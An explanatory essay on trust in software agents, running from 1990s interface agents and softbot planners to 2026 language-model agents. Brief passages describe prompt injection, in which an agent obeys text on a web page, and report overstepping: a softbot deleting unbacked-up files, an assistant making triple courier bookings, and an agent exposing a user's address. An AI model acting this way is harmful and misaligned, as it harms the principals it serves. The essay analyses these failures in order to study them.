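# Trust and verifiability in software agents acting for people: early proposals and their open problems

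## Software agents and what it means to trust one

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf and has some freedom to choose how. The idea became popular in the mid-1990s, when researchers in universities and companies planned agents that would filter their owners' mail, compare prices, book flights and sign contracts. Such agents need access to private information and often to money, so some of the same researchers asked from the start how owners could know that their agents served them faithfully.

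### What the early agents were

*Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) defines an agent as "someone who acts on your behalf", like a travel agent or an insurance agent. It also lists qualities that researchers wanted at the time. An agent should work out for itself how to achieve the result a user requests, ask questions when a request is unclear, and sometimes refuse. It should start work unprompted when circumstances change, learn its user's preferences, and perhaps have a personality or move from machine to machine. No agent had all of these qualities, and researchers disagreed about which ones mattered. The important quality for trust is discretion, the freedom to decide how to act. A script that copies the same folder every night also acts for its owner, but it makes no decisions, so the owner can check it by reading it once.

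Three designs recur in the literature. An interface agent worked alongside users on their own computers and learned from what they did. The review *Interface agents* quotes Pattie Maes of MIT, who compared such an agent to a personal assistant who shares the user's work environment. A softbot, or software robot, took a goal from the user and planned a series of computer commands to reach it, using file-transfer and mail commands where a robot would use its arms. A mobile agent moved between computers while it ran, carrying its data with it, and then returned to report.

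People wanted agents because the ordinary way of using a computer, in which the user had to start every task and watch over it, did not scale. Maes argued in a 1994 article, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, that this would have to change if untrained users were to make good use of networks. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003) pointed out in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* that, for example, a buyer looking for the lowest price had to visit every site that sold the item and compare by hand. Portable devices made this harder because their connections were slow and costly and often dropped out. A mobile agent could run the search on the network while its owner was offline.

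In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, Guttman, Moukas and Maes gave a sensible rule for deciding which purchases to hand over to an agent. An agent is more appropriate the more time and money it saves, the easier it is for the buyer to express a preference, the less harm a poor choice would do, and the more the buyer would lose by missing an opportunity.

The standard example of what a software agent might do for someone was arranging travel. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu imagined a trip from a town outside London to the American East Coast. Ordinarily, a secretary would ring a travel agent, who would ring airlines, hotels and car-hire firms. A personal software travel agent was supposed to negotiate with other software agents instead, and produce the itinerary with little or no human help. Nwana and Ndumu worked at British Telecom's laboratories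 and had built a demonstrator of this kind, which gives some weight to their gloomy view of the field. "Agent" had become a buzzword around 1994, but five years later hardly any systems of cooperating agents were in real use. They counted trust, privacy and security among the open problems, but put more of the blame for this on mundane ones, above all the lack of a shared vocabulary that would let agents from different companies interpret a term like "first leg" the same way.

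### Trust, trustworthiness and verifiability

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, called the owner, user or originator in the early papers. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. This authority makes delegation risky. A program that lists fares can waste its principal's time, but if it also holds the principal's credit card, it can spend their money.

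Trust, trustworthiness and verifiability are easily confused. Trust is a principal's willingness to rely on an agent whose actions the principal does not directly control. An agent is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it. A claim about an agent's behaviour is verifiable if someone other than the agent can check it.

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Boston on Friday, for no more than $400. The agent books a seat for $380, and the traveller is pleased. If the company behind the agent takes a commission from one airline, and the agent passed over a rival's seat at $310, the traveller's trust is misplaced. If the agent searched every fare and $380 was the lowest, the agent is trustworthy, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it did its job, because it runs on its maker's computers, its code is secret, and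 fares have moved by the time anyone could repeat the search. The traveller gets the same ticket at the same price in both cases, so a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent is trustworthy, at least for qualities that the customer cannot see.

Each of an agent's claims also has to be verified separately. A receipt shows what the agent paid for a flight, but checking that the flight was the cheapest requires the other fares too. Etzioni and Weld faced a similar problem when they built their softbot. After it had consulted the airline reservation system SABRE, they let it conclude that it had the price of every flight between two cities, because without some such assumption it could never call any flight the cheapest. They described this kind of reasoning as both essential and dangerous. If the softbot received news of a fare increase or a new flight, it withdrew the conclusion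 and looked again. So even an honest agent's "cheapest" means cheapest among the fares in the sources it searched, and anyone checking the claim also has to check how completely those sources cover the available fares.

Etzioni and Weld thought trust alone was not enough. They wrote that a powerful agent is "more dangerous than desirable" without some guarantee that it respects its master's goals and interests.

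### What ordinary computer security took for granted

It might seem that existing security measures could supply the guarantee. After all, operating systems had long controlled what programs could do. David Chess of IBM explained why this would not work for programs that travel between computers. Chess, in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems* (1998), listed the assumptions behind most computer security and put next to each one its negation. Claessens and colleagues condense the list to four assumptions:

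- A program acts for a person whom the system can easily identify, and that person intends the actions.
- Programs come from identifiable and generally trusted sources, so Trojan horses (programs that do something other than what the user expects) are rare.
- Threats come from attackers who run malicious programs, so it is enough to check who the user is and to hold the user's programs to what that user may do.
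- Programs do not move from one system to another unless a person deliberately sends them.

Delegation undermines the assumption that people intend whatever their programs do. When someone types a command to delete a file, the system checks whether that person may delete it and assumes that they want to. That assumption can fail when an agent chooses the command. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, gave the example of a user who asks a softbot to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot could comply by deleting irreplaceable documents that it had never backed up. The operating system would allow this because the user had the right to delete those documents, even though the user did not want them deleted. Chess made the general point that the user's rights no longer settle whether a program's action should go ahead, since the program may not reflect what the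 user intends.

The same gap worries the other party to a transaction. Claessens and colleagues noted that a user might deny having sent an agent, or refuse to honour a payment it had made. A digital signature on the agent only partly solves this problem, because it proves who owns the agent but not that the owner meant to send it to that particular shop at that moment.

Checking the user's identity is no better a defence. In the disk example, the check succeeds because the program is the user's own. Chess concluded that a system may have to treat different actions by the same user differently. For instance, a principal might let an agent read a calendar but not want it to make payments under the same login.

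Mobile agents most clearly violate the assumptions about where programs come from and about their staying on one machine. An airline's computer that accepts visiting agents runs code written by strangers, and that code initiates its own transfer to the computer. The agent's principal has a similar worry. A software maker normally counts on law and custom to restrain the people who run its product, but the principal of a mobile agent may know nothing about who operates the next machine on the agent's route.

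Claessens and colleagues conceded that ordinary computing, and not only agents, had already strained the assumptions. By 2003, e-mails carried code that ran on opening, web pages contained small programs, and users ran software from unknown sources without hesitation. This is a fair point about where programs come from, but it doesn't address the gap between a user's rights and a user's intentions. That problem comes with delegation, whether or not the agent moves between machines. The Washington softbot never left its own machine, and Etzioni and Weld saw no reason why it should, yet it could still use its principal's rights for something its principal did not want.

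### Where delegation fails

In 2001 Jim Youll, who worked on agents for electronic commerce, identified four points at which delegation can go wrong. All four apply to the Boston order. Andrew Patrick of Canada's National Research Council reported them in a 2002 article about what leads people to accept agents. The instructions may be unclear or the agent may misread them; the agent may carry them out wrongly or do more than the principal asked; it may leak private data; or someone may attack it.

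An agent may misunderstand what the traveller means by "Friday". The traveller may want to leave that day, or may have a meeting in Boston at nine that morning and need to arrive the night before. The $400 may cover one direction or both. The order was unclear if the traveller never mentioned the meeting, but the agent misread it if it was told about the meeting and still booked a Friday afternoon departure. Etzioni and Weld considered such gaps normal and had their softbot treat a request as a hint about what the user wanted. Told to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), it looked up every Mitchell there and asked the user to choose only if there were several. It also asked before starting a search that would use too many resources. No setting eliminates the problem, since an agent that asks about everything rarely misreads an order but gives back much of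 the work the principal wanted to hand off.

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still carry it out wrongly or do too much. It might book Saturday by mistake, reserve seats on two airlines to be safe, or get the cash price down to almost nothing by spending frequent-flyer miles that the traveller was saving for a family holiday. Spending the miles literally satisfies the order, just as deleting the documents satisfied the request about the disk. When United Airlines barred outside AI agents from booking its flights in November 2026, it warned of unintended purchases, account changes and the use of customers' miles, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports a milder case from Bengaluru. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant, asked an assistant on WhatsApp to book a courier and got bookings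 on three platforms, a delayed refund, and a delivery worker who begged him to stop the assistant from calling every minute.

To buy the ticket, the agent needs the traveller's name and card number, and it has to pass some of this to the airline. It leaks private data if it shares more than the booking requires or shares the data with anyone else. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* mentions an obvious leak, in which Meta's agent Muse exposed a user's address online. Other leaks would be hard to notice, such as an agent revealing the $400 limit to the airline, which tells the seller how much the buyer will pay.

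In an attack, an outsider tries to make the agent fail. If the Boston agent is mobile and visits each airline's computer in turn, a dishonest airline could erase a rival's lower offer from the agent's memory. An agent that stays on one computer and reads web pages is instead exposed to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text on a page, such as an order to buy the premium fare, as instructions.

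Youll's list is useful, though its parts overlap. An attack usually does its damage by causing one of the other failures, such as overspending or giving away data, so a spending cap can limit the harm from an attack without preventing it. The agent that earns a commission is harder to place. It interpreted the order correctly, leaked nothing, and was not attacked. It belongs under wrong execution, since the traveller asked for the cheapest seat and did not get it, but the cause was somebody's interest rather than a mistake, so more careful programming would not fix it.

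### Agents built on language models

In a language-model agent, a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, chooses the actions. The principal can give it an order in everyday words, whereas the Washington softbot needed a form that it could translate into logic. Consumer versions became popular in 2026. *One Tech Tip* (Huamani, 2026) describes Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, xAI's Grok Bot and Instinct, from the startup Spear Street Technology. People ask them to sort an inbox, write a tedious e-mail, buy groceries, reserve a table or book a flight. To do this well, the agents may need access to the person's inbox, calendar, identity details, card number and even bank account. In *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (CBS News, 2026), one user says that an agent returned her online purchases, getting her $250 back, and booked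 an appointment with her electric company, saving her about 40 minutes.

*AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber handled 320 million rides and food deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and that agents booked only four of the rides and 500 of the deliveries. A marketing director at a customer-service software firm told Osmonbekov that shoppers do not yet trust agents to choose for them. The director may be right, but Uber's figures are weak evidence for this because ordering a ride by hand takes a median of 50 seconds. By the rule that Guttman and colleagues gave for purchases, an errand that short is a poor candidate for an agent, however trustworthy the agent is.

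Booking a flight takes longer, and the airline may not allow an agent to do it. Southwest lets ChatGPT users see its flights, while United opposes any unauthorised agent. One of United's reasons, according to CBS News, is that federal rules require travellers to confirm in person that their luggage contains nothing banned, so an agent that checks in for them could break those rules.

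## How interface agents were meant to earn their users' trust

In a 1994 article for a wide audience, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued that an agent should earn its user's trust as a new assistant does, by taking on a little work at first and more as it proves reliable. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, she saw two problems. An agent needs competence, the knowledge of when and how to help, and its user needs to feel comfortable delegating to it.

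Some older interface agents followed rules that users wrote themselves. This took skill and effort, and users could trust the agent only as far as they trusted their own programming. For other agents, engineers supplied the knowledge in advance. That was a huge amount of work, and Maes, in *Intelligent Software*, added that people might find it hard to trust an agent that someone else had instructed. Her alternative was an agent that starts out knowing very little and learns by watching its user. This works only if the user repeats much the same actions, so that the agent has something to learn. Users also have to differ from one another, since otherwise an engineer could write one set of rules for everybody.

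### From watching to acting

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an interface agent that records what its user does as pairs of situations and actions. For a mail agent, the situation is a message, described by features that a programmer has chosen, such as the sender, the people copied in, keywords in the subject line, and whether the user has read or answered it. The action is what the user then did with the message, such as filing it in a particular folder.

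When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from each stored message by comparing the two feature by feature and adding up the differences. Features that have predicted the user's actions well get more weight. If one sender's messages nearly always end up in the same folder, the sender's name gets a large weight. Two different names can also count as close if the user has tended to treat their mail alike.

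The agent then looks at the few nearest cases and gives each one a vote equal to one divided by its distance, so that closer cases count for more. The action with the highest total becomes its prediction. Suppose a parent receives a message from a school's mailing list, and these are the five nearest cases (the numbers are invented):

| Stored message | Distance | What the parent did | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
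| A | 1 | Filed it under "School" | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | Filed it under "School" | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | Deleted it | 0.50 |
| D | 4 | Filed it under "School" | 0.25 |
| E | 4 | Filed it under "School" | 0.25 |

Filing wins by 2.00 to 0.50. The agent also calculates how confident it should be. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, used five nearest cases and a formula that amounts to this:

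confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)] × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case that supports the prediction, and n₁ is the number of such cases among the five. The figures d₂ and n₂ measure the same things for cases in which the user did something else. The counts leave out cases beyond a maximum distance, so the last part of the formula lowers the agent's confidence when few past cases resemble the new situation. The agent treats a negative result as zero.

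For the school's message, d₁/n₁ is 1/4 and d₂/n₂ is 2/1, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.125. All five cases are near enough to count, so the confidence is 1 − 0.125, or 0.875. A more ambiguous message would give a much lower confidence. If the parent had filed two of the nearest cases, at distances 2 and 4, and answered the other three, at distances 4, 4 and 5, the agent would still predict filing, by a score of 0.75 to 0.70, but with a confidence of only 0.25.

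The user sets two confidence thresholds that determine what the agent may do. The agent suggests an action when its confidence is above the lower threshold, called "tell-me". When its confidence is above the higher one, called "do-it", it acts without asking and records the action in a report the user can read later. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would offer to file the school's message and stay silent about the ambiguous one. If the parent accepts the offer, the agent adds the message to its memory. Later, another message from the school might have four filed cases nearby, the closest at a distance of 0.5, and one deleted case at 2.5. The agent's confidence would then be 0.95, so it would file the message itself.

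Each action has its own confidence thresholds. A cautious user can let the agent file mail at 0.9 but require 0.99 before it deletes anything, because a deletion is harder to reverse.

Learning by watching the user is slow, so Maes gave her agents other ways to learn. Users could correct an agent when its prediction was wrong. They could also train the mail agent by creating a dummy message from a certain person and dragging it to the right folder. Agents could also query each other. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Maes said that her group's agents had been learning the same things independently, such as that mailing-list messages matter less than personal ones. She said they learned faster once they shared their experience.

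### What the prototypes showed

Maes and Kozierok built a mail agent and a calendar agent, and reported on the calendar agent in more detail. To test several months of scheduling quickly, they invented a research group, largely modelled on real people, and gave its members timetables and preferences about when to meet. They wrote a series of invitations and each person's replies, and seven agents tried to predict the replies.

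Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random, but errors became much rarer after that. Confidence rose in the correct predictions and stayed low in nearly all the wrong ones. This matters more than overall accuracy, because the do-it threshold protects the user only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. Kozierok and Maes intended to show users graphs of their own agents' right and wrong predictions to help them choose sensible thresholds.

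The agents also had to schedule two meetings of the whole group. For the first, they found a time that suited everyone. The time they chose for the second was inconvenient for two people, but the researchers checked by hand and found that no better one existed.

These are good results for the early 1990s, but the users were simulated, and the researchers had given them stable preferences. Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that real people are less consistent and that agents would probably take longer to learn their habits. They had only just begun trials of the calendar agent in their own office. The experiment showed that the method could learn a user's habits, but it couldn't show that anyone would come to trust the agent, since no real people took part.

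### Why learning slowly was supposed to help

Maes thought the agent's slow development had an advantage. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time", she told *Wired*. Maes and Kozierok thought it was probably a bad idea to give someone an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start, because the user would feel a loss of control and understanding. If the agent's abilities grew gradually, the user would have time to understand how it made decisions, and could wait to delegate anything until satisfied with its predictions.

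Explanations were supposed to help users trust the agent sooner. The agent could justify a suggestion by showing the user similar past situations and pointing out the similarities. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, reported that Maes believed trust grows fastest when agents can explain their decisions. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen also helped by showing whether the agent was working, offering a suggestion or unsure what to do.

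Because the agent decided by comparing cases, the examples it displayed to explain a decision were the ones that had produced it. A user who thought a comparison was silly had found a real fault in how the agent decided, and could correct it. When a language model writes a fluent account of why it did something, the user has no such assurance that the account matches the cause.

Researchers were slow to investigate whether gradual learning and explanation build users' trust. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) still found that little work had examined what influences users' trust in such agents. They studied test users of an adaptive assistant called CALO and identified eight themes that significantly affected trust.

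### Shneiderman's objection

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland doubted that people should delegate to such agents at all. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that show users the objects they are working on, let them act by pointing, display the result at once, and make it easy to undo. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he argued that people want to feel in control of a computer, and that when they feel in control they can accept responsibility for what they do with it.

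In Shneiderman's view, an agent that is usually right can still be a bad tool. After a surprising change, users have to stop and work out what happened, and they may worry about the next surprise or be unable to restore what they had before. The agent could ask first, but that would interrupt them. He also complained that advocates of agents avoided discussing who is responsible for failures and rarely let users monitor what an agent was doing. The second complaint was unfair to Maes, whose agents reported their actions and let users set the thresholds.

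Shneiderman and Maes debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. To show what he wanted in place of agents, Shneiderman presented a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Officials were supposed to decide within 25 days, and anyone looking at the chart could see how many cases had taken longer. The chart also contained some strange lines, which his group thought were a bug until they clicked on them and found drug arrests from a single day. He said it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person would notice by eye.

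Maes replied that she also wanted good displays, and that agents would work alongside them. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, whereas hers were untrained people facing the Web, which was too large and disorderly to chart. She added that people don't want to do some jobs however good the interface is, and that she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. She didn't mind giving up control over the details as long as someone did the job reasonably well and saved her time. But she agreed that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it.

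Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the debate with that camera, and almost every picture came out blurred. He hadn't known that the camera focuses on whatever is in the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman held himself partly responsible for not explaining the camera, along with the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer, for giving too little feedback. The case supports what both speakers believed about understanding, since people can happily delegate focusing for years but still need to know how the camera chooses its target.

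Near the end of the debate, an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she worked on problems where an error does little harm, such as recommending the wrong Web page, because an agent that was always right would be very hard to make. I think this was the most important exchange, because it limits what her method can justify.

Her agents did handle small sums. In a marketplace called Kasbah, a student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a second-hand CD and accept no less than $9. This minimum price capped the student's loss however badly the agent bargained.

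### What makes people accept an agent

Andrew Patrick's 2002 article, which relayed Youll's four points of failure, also offered a model of why people accept or reject agents. In this model, trust makes a person more willing to use an agent, and perceived risk makes them less willing. Trust depends on good past experience, predictable performance, full information about what the agent does, clear communication, a well-designed interface, a sense of shared values and the person's general readiness to trust. Perceived risk rises with uncertainty, the amount of personal detail the agent needs and a lack of alternatives. Patrick thought the agent's autonomy might affect perceived risk the most.

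The model helps explain the appeal of Maes's thresholds. A new user who has little experience on which to base trust can set them high to keep the agent's autonomy low, then lower them later. But both sides of the model concern what people feel, so a company could make its agent more acceptable either by reducing the real risk or by making it harder to notice.

Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis approached the subject in 1997 by reviewing research on how people delegate to one another. They treated delegation as a trade-off between the time saved and the work of explaining the task, deciding how far to trust the delegate and checking the results.

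Timothy Bickmore and Justine Cassell, also at the MIT Media Laboratory, tried to build trust through conversation. *Relational Agents* (2001) describes REA, a life-sized animated estate agent on a large screen that interviewed people about the home they wanted. Between questions, REA could chat about the weather or tell stories about the laboratory. Each topic had a required level of closeness, and the program kept an estimate of how close it was to the user. If the estimate was too low for a sensitive question, such as one about money, REA could make small talk first.

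The researchers had people talk with one of two versions of such an agent, then assessed their trust in it. Small talk affected trust among extroverts, and it worked without any improvement in the agent's knowledge of housing.

Small talk can give people evidence about each other, because each can notice whether the other is attentive or knows the business. REA's small talk gave users much less evidence because, as Bickmore and Cassell described it, the program ignored the content of many replies and moved on as soon as the user had said anything. A buyer could feel understood even when the program had not processed the answer.

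### Good records and rare mistakes

Maes's method is better than small talk in this respect, because a record of correct predictions is evidence of competence. But it is mostly evidence about ordinary cases. Suppose that one in every 500 messages would cause serious trouble if misfiled, such as a note from the school asking for a signed medical form by Friday. After 200 messages, there is about a 67% chance that the agent has not handled any of these. In that case, its record may be perfect and the parent may reasonably feel ready to lower the do-it threshold, even though there is no evidence of how the agent handles the most important messages.

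The agent's confidence score measures how closely past cases resemble the new one and how well they agree, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. If a school's urgent note has the same sender and much the same subject line as its newsletters, the agent will give the wrong action a high score. Setting a separate threshold for each action only partly helps, because filing a newsletter and filing the urgent note count as the same action but have very different consequences.

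The agent's memory makes matters slightly worse. When the memory was full, Maes and Kozierok's agent deleted the oldest example, which helped it keep up with the user's changing habits. But the last example of a rare case is likely to be old by the time the case recurs, so the agent may have already deleted a correction that the user made a year ago.

### Approving what language-model agents do

Maes recommended that an agent gain competence gradually, while its user learned to trust it. Language-model agents are instead capable from the first day, because a company has trained them before the user gives any instructions. Many of them ask permission before certain actions, so the user has to attend to some decisions that Maes's design settled with the do-it threshold, the confidence level above which an agent acted without asking.

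The best measurements come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, a programming agent that normally asks before it changes files or runs commands. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. This looks like the growth of trust that Maes predicted. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it is less useful for a payment or an e-mail, where the user may notice a mistake only after the agent has sent it.

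Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests, and warned that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone can't establish how careful the users were. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful, a careful user might refuse those ten and another 60 for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different approach. A careless user might refuse 70 at random and approve about nine of the harmful ones. Both would have an approval rate of 93%. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to mix known bad requests in with the good ones and count how many each user refused.

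## Planners that refuse harmful ways of carrying out an order

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a softbot that is asked to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. This does what the user asked, so the softbot has not malfunctioned. Asking the user to approve each step is one defence, but it works only while the user pays attention. Weld and Etzioni instead tried to design a planner that would not choose such a plan.

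The title refers to a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov in which robots obey three laws. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Weld and Etzioni borrowed this ranking and asked how to define harm precisely enough for a program to check for it. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and offered their method to show what technical problems would arise and how someone might solve them, without claiming to have found the right definition.

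### How a planner chooses its actions

The method extends classical planning, in which a program works out a whole sequence of actions before taking any of them. The program describes the world as a list of facts, such as "paper.tex is a file" or "notes.txt is compressed". This list is called a state. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. A goal is something the user wants to be true at the end.

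Many planners work backwards from the goal. Suppose the user wants to print a compressed file. The print command requires an uncompressed file, so the planner makes "the file is uncompressed" a subgoal, looks for an action that achieves it, and puts that action before printing. Such planners also check for threats, which are actions that would undo a fact another step needs. If the user wants the file compressed again, the planner has to compress it after printing. Weld and Etzioni extended this check to facts that the plan doesn't need but the user wants to preserve.

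Weld and Etzioni chose this approach mainly because it took less computation and manual work than the alternatives. One alternative was to give the agent a numerical score for every state of the world, so that losing a document would count heavily against a plan. But the agent would then have to find the best plan rather than an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. Another was to make the agent prove that each action was harmless before taking it, which Weld and Etzioni considered elegant but computationally intractable. A third was to hand-build simple agents that never did any damage, but researchers would have to repeat the work for each new task and for each user with a different idea of harm.

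### Two kinds of constraint

The first kind of constraint, dont-disturb, is for conditions that the agent must never break. A user who wants to protect documents without backups could write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file. The condition requires that each file has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk.

To define obedience to a constraint, let W₀ be the state of the world when the user gives the order, and Wⱼ the state after the agent's jth action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if the following is true for every j from 1 to n, and for every substitution θ, which replaces the variables in C with particular things:

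if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the condition follows from the description of the world. So if paper.tex met the condition at the start, the file must still meet it after every action.

Dont-disturb forbids only new violations of a condition, so the agent doesn't have to fix any that existed at the start. Weld and Etzioni imagined a constraint that protects all of Gore's files from being read. If one of the files is already readable, the agent doesn't have to hide it, but it must not expose any of the others.

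This is also why any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. A user could combine "every file is readable" with "every file is unreadable". These would contradict each other as ordinary rules, but as dont-disturb constraints they require the agent to leave each file's readability unchanged. Ordinary rules about behaviour require a condition to be true over some period, and no general procedure can decide whether a set of them is consistent. Weld and Etzioni avoided that problem, but they guarantee only that the agent can obey all its constraints at once, not that it can do anything useful while obeying them.

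The second kind, restore, lets the agent break a condition temporarily as long as it cleans up afterwards. With restore(compressed(f)), a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them but should compress them again when it finishes. For a goal G and a final state Wₙ, the definition is:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbol ¬ means "not". The last part covers orders that contradict the constraint. For example, someone who asks for an uncompressed file presumably doesn't want the agent to compress it again.

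Dont-disturb constraints override the user's order, and the order overrides restore constraints. If a softbot can free disk space only by deleting protected documents, it refuses. If it can carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, it does so. The formula doesn't quite capture this second case, because it allows a mess only when the goal itself requires one, not when the mess is an unavoidable by-product. In practice, the planner gives up on any cleanup that proves impossible.

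### Checking the order to free disk space

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and calculates when the effect would break the constraint. Suppose the constraint is "P or Q" and the action makes P false. The action then breaks the constraint only if Q is false too, so the test returns "not Q". If the effect can never break the constraint, the test returns "false" and the planner carries on. Otherwise the planner has four possible responses:

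- It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start. A softbot may delete a temporary file that it made itself, because that file did not exist at the start either.
- It can confront the effect if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, by adding a subgoal of preventing those circumstances. For example, moving a file may overwrite another file of the same name, so the planner can first make sure that the destination contains no such file.
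- It can evade the harm by making the rest of the constraint true, so that the effect no longer breaks it.
- It can refuse to add the action, and go back to look for another way of achieving the subgoal.

In the disk example, the planner considers deleting paper.tex. Deleting it would make "paper.tex is a file" false, and the constraint requires every file to exist or to be on tape. The test therefore returns "paper.tex is not on tape", meaning the deletion would do harm if there is no tape copy.

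The planner can't disavow the deletion, because paper.tex existed when the user gave the order. It can't confront it either, since deleting a file removes it in all circumstances. But it can evade the harm by adding the subgoal "paper.tex is on tape", which an archiving command achieves. Deleting the file doesn't put it on tape, so the new plan archives paper.tex first and then deletes it. If the tape drive is broken, the planner refuses to delete paper.tex and looks for other ways to free space, such as deleting files that already have copies. If it finds none, it refuses the whole order and disk use stays above 90%.

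These checks take little computation. Testing an action against a constraint takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint. For example, an action with three effects and a constraint with two statements need about six comparisons. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition to prevent. Refusing takes constant time. Evading requires the planner to work out what must be true before the action for the constraint to hold after it.

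The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search. But it may also force the planner to look for a much longer plan, or to search forever without finding one.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring these constraints. It then checks each of the plan's effects against them and adds a cleanup goal for every fact that was true at the start but that the plan would leave false. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

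The planner also has to test the cleaning actions, because they can make new messes. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

The method fails when the first phase chooses a plan whose mess cannot be cleaned up. Suppose a user wants a black-and-white print of a colour photograph and has a restore constraint that keeps photographs in colour. The softbot could convert the photograph and print it, or print the original with a black-and-white setting. Both plans produce the print, and because the first phase ignores tidiness, the planner may convert the photograph. No later action can restore the colours, so the second phase drops the cleanup goal, even though the other plan would have made no mess.

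The planner could return to the first phase whenever cleanup failed, but it might then have to search every possible way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because people have arranged kitchens and computer systems so that most actions are reversible, as when one command compresses a file and another uncompresses it. They also conjectured that the planner could usually achieve the cleanup goals one at a time, in any order. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

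A restore constraint does not help with resources the agent has to use up. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and that the question is how many. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may again require examining every plan.

### What the method takes for granted

Weld and Etzioni made three assumptions that are false of most computers: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nobody else changes anything while it works, and its actions have entirely predictable effects. They considered weakening the first two the most important remaining problem.

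If the softbot's information is wrong, a plan it classifies as safe may still cause harm. For example, its record may list paper.tex as archived on a tape that somebody has since reused. The planner would then treat deleting the document as harmless, and the document would be lost.

A less obvious problem is that dont-disturb doesn't protect files that people create after the softbot has started. The constraint covers only what met its condition when the user gave the order, which sensibly lets the softbot delete its own temporary files. But suppose the user later saves a new document, and the softbot then runs a command that empties the whole folder. The document has no copy on tape, yet the constraint doesn't prevent its deletion because the document didn't exist when the user gave the order.

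The method also requires a person to list every kind of harm in advance, and even the constraint on deletion has a gap. A softbot could free space by erasing the contents of paper.tex and leaving an empty file with the same name, which would satisfy the constraint but lose the text. The user could add a constraint on the contents of files, but would have to think of it first. A broad constraint, such as one against changing any file, would prevent the damage but also stop the softbot from doing much of its job. Etzioni later proposed rules for AI that, according to Robohub, start from the laws that bind the human operator. Such rules would save users from writing some constraints, but the law generally lets people delete their own documents.

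### Protecting people from themselves

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni called an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves, and noted that computers already do a little of this when they ask whether a user really wants to delete everything. They sketched an extension in which each constraint names whoever it applies to. A constraint naming "self" would restrict only the agent. One naming "Sam" would have the agent tidy up after Sam and try to stop Sam from doing damage, and one naming "everyone" would extend this to all users.

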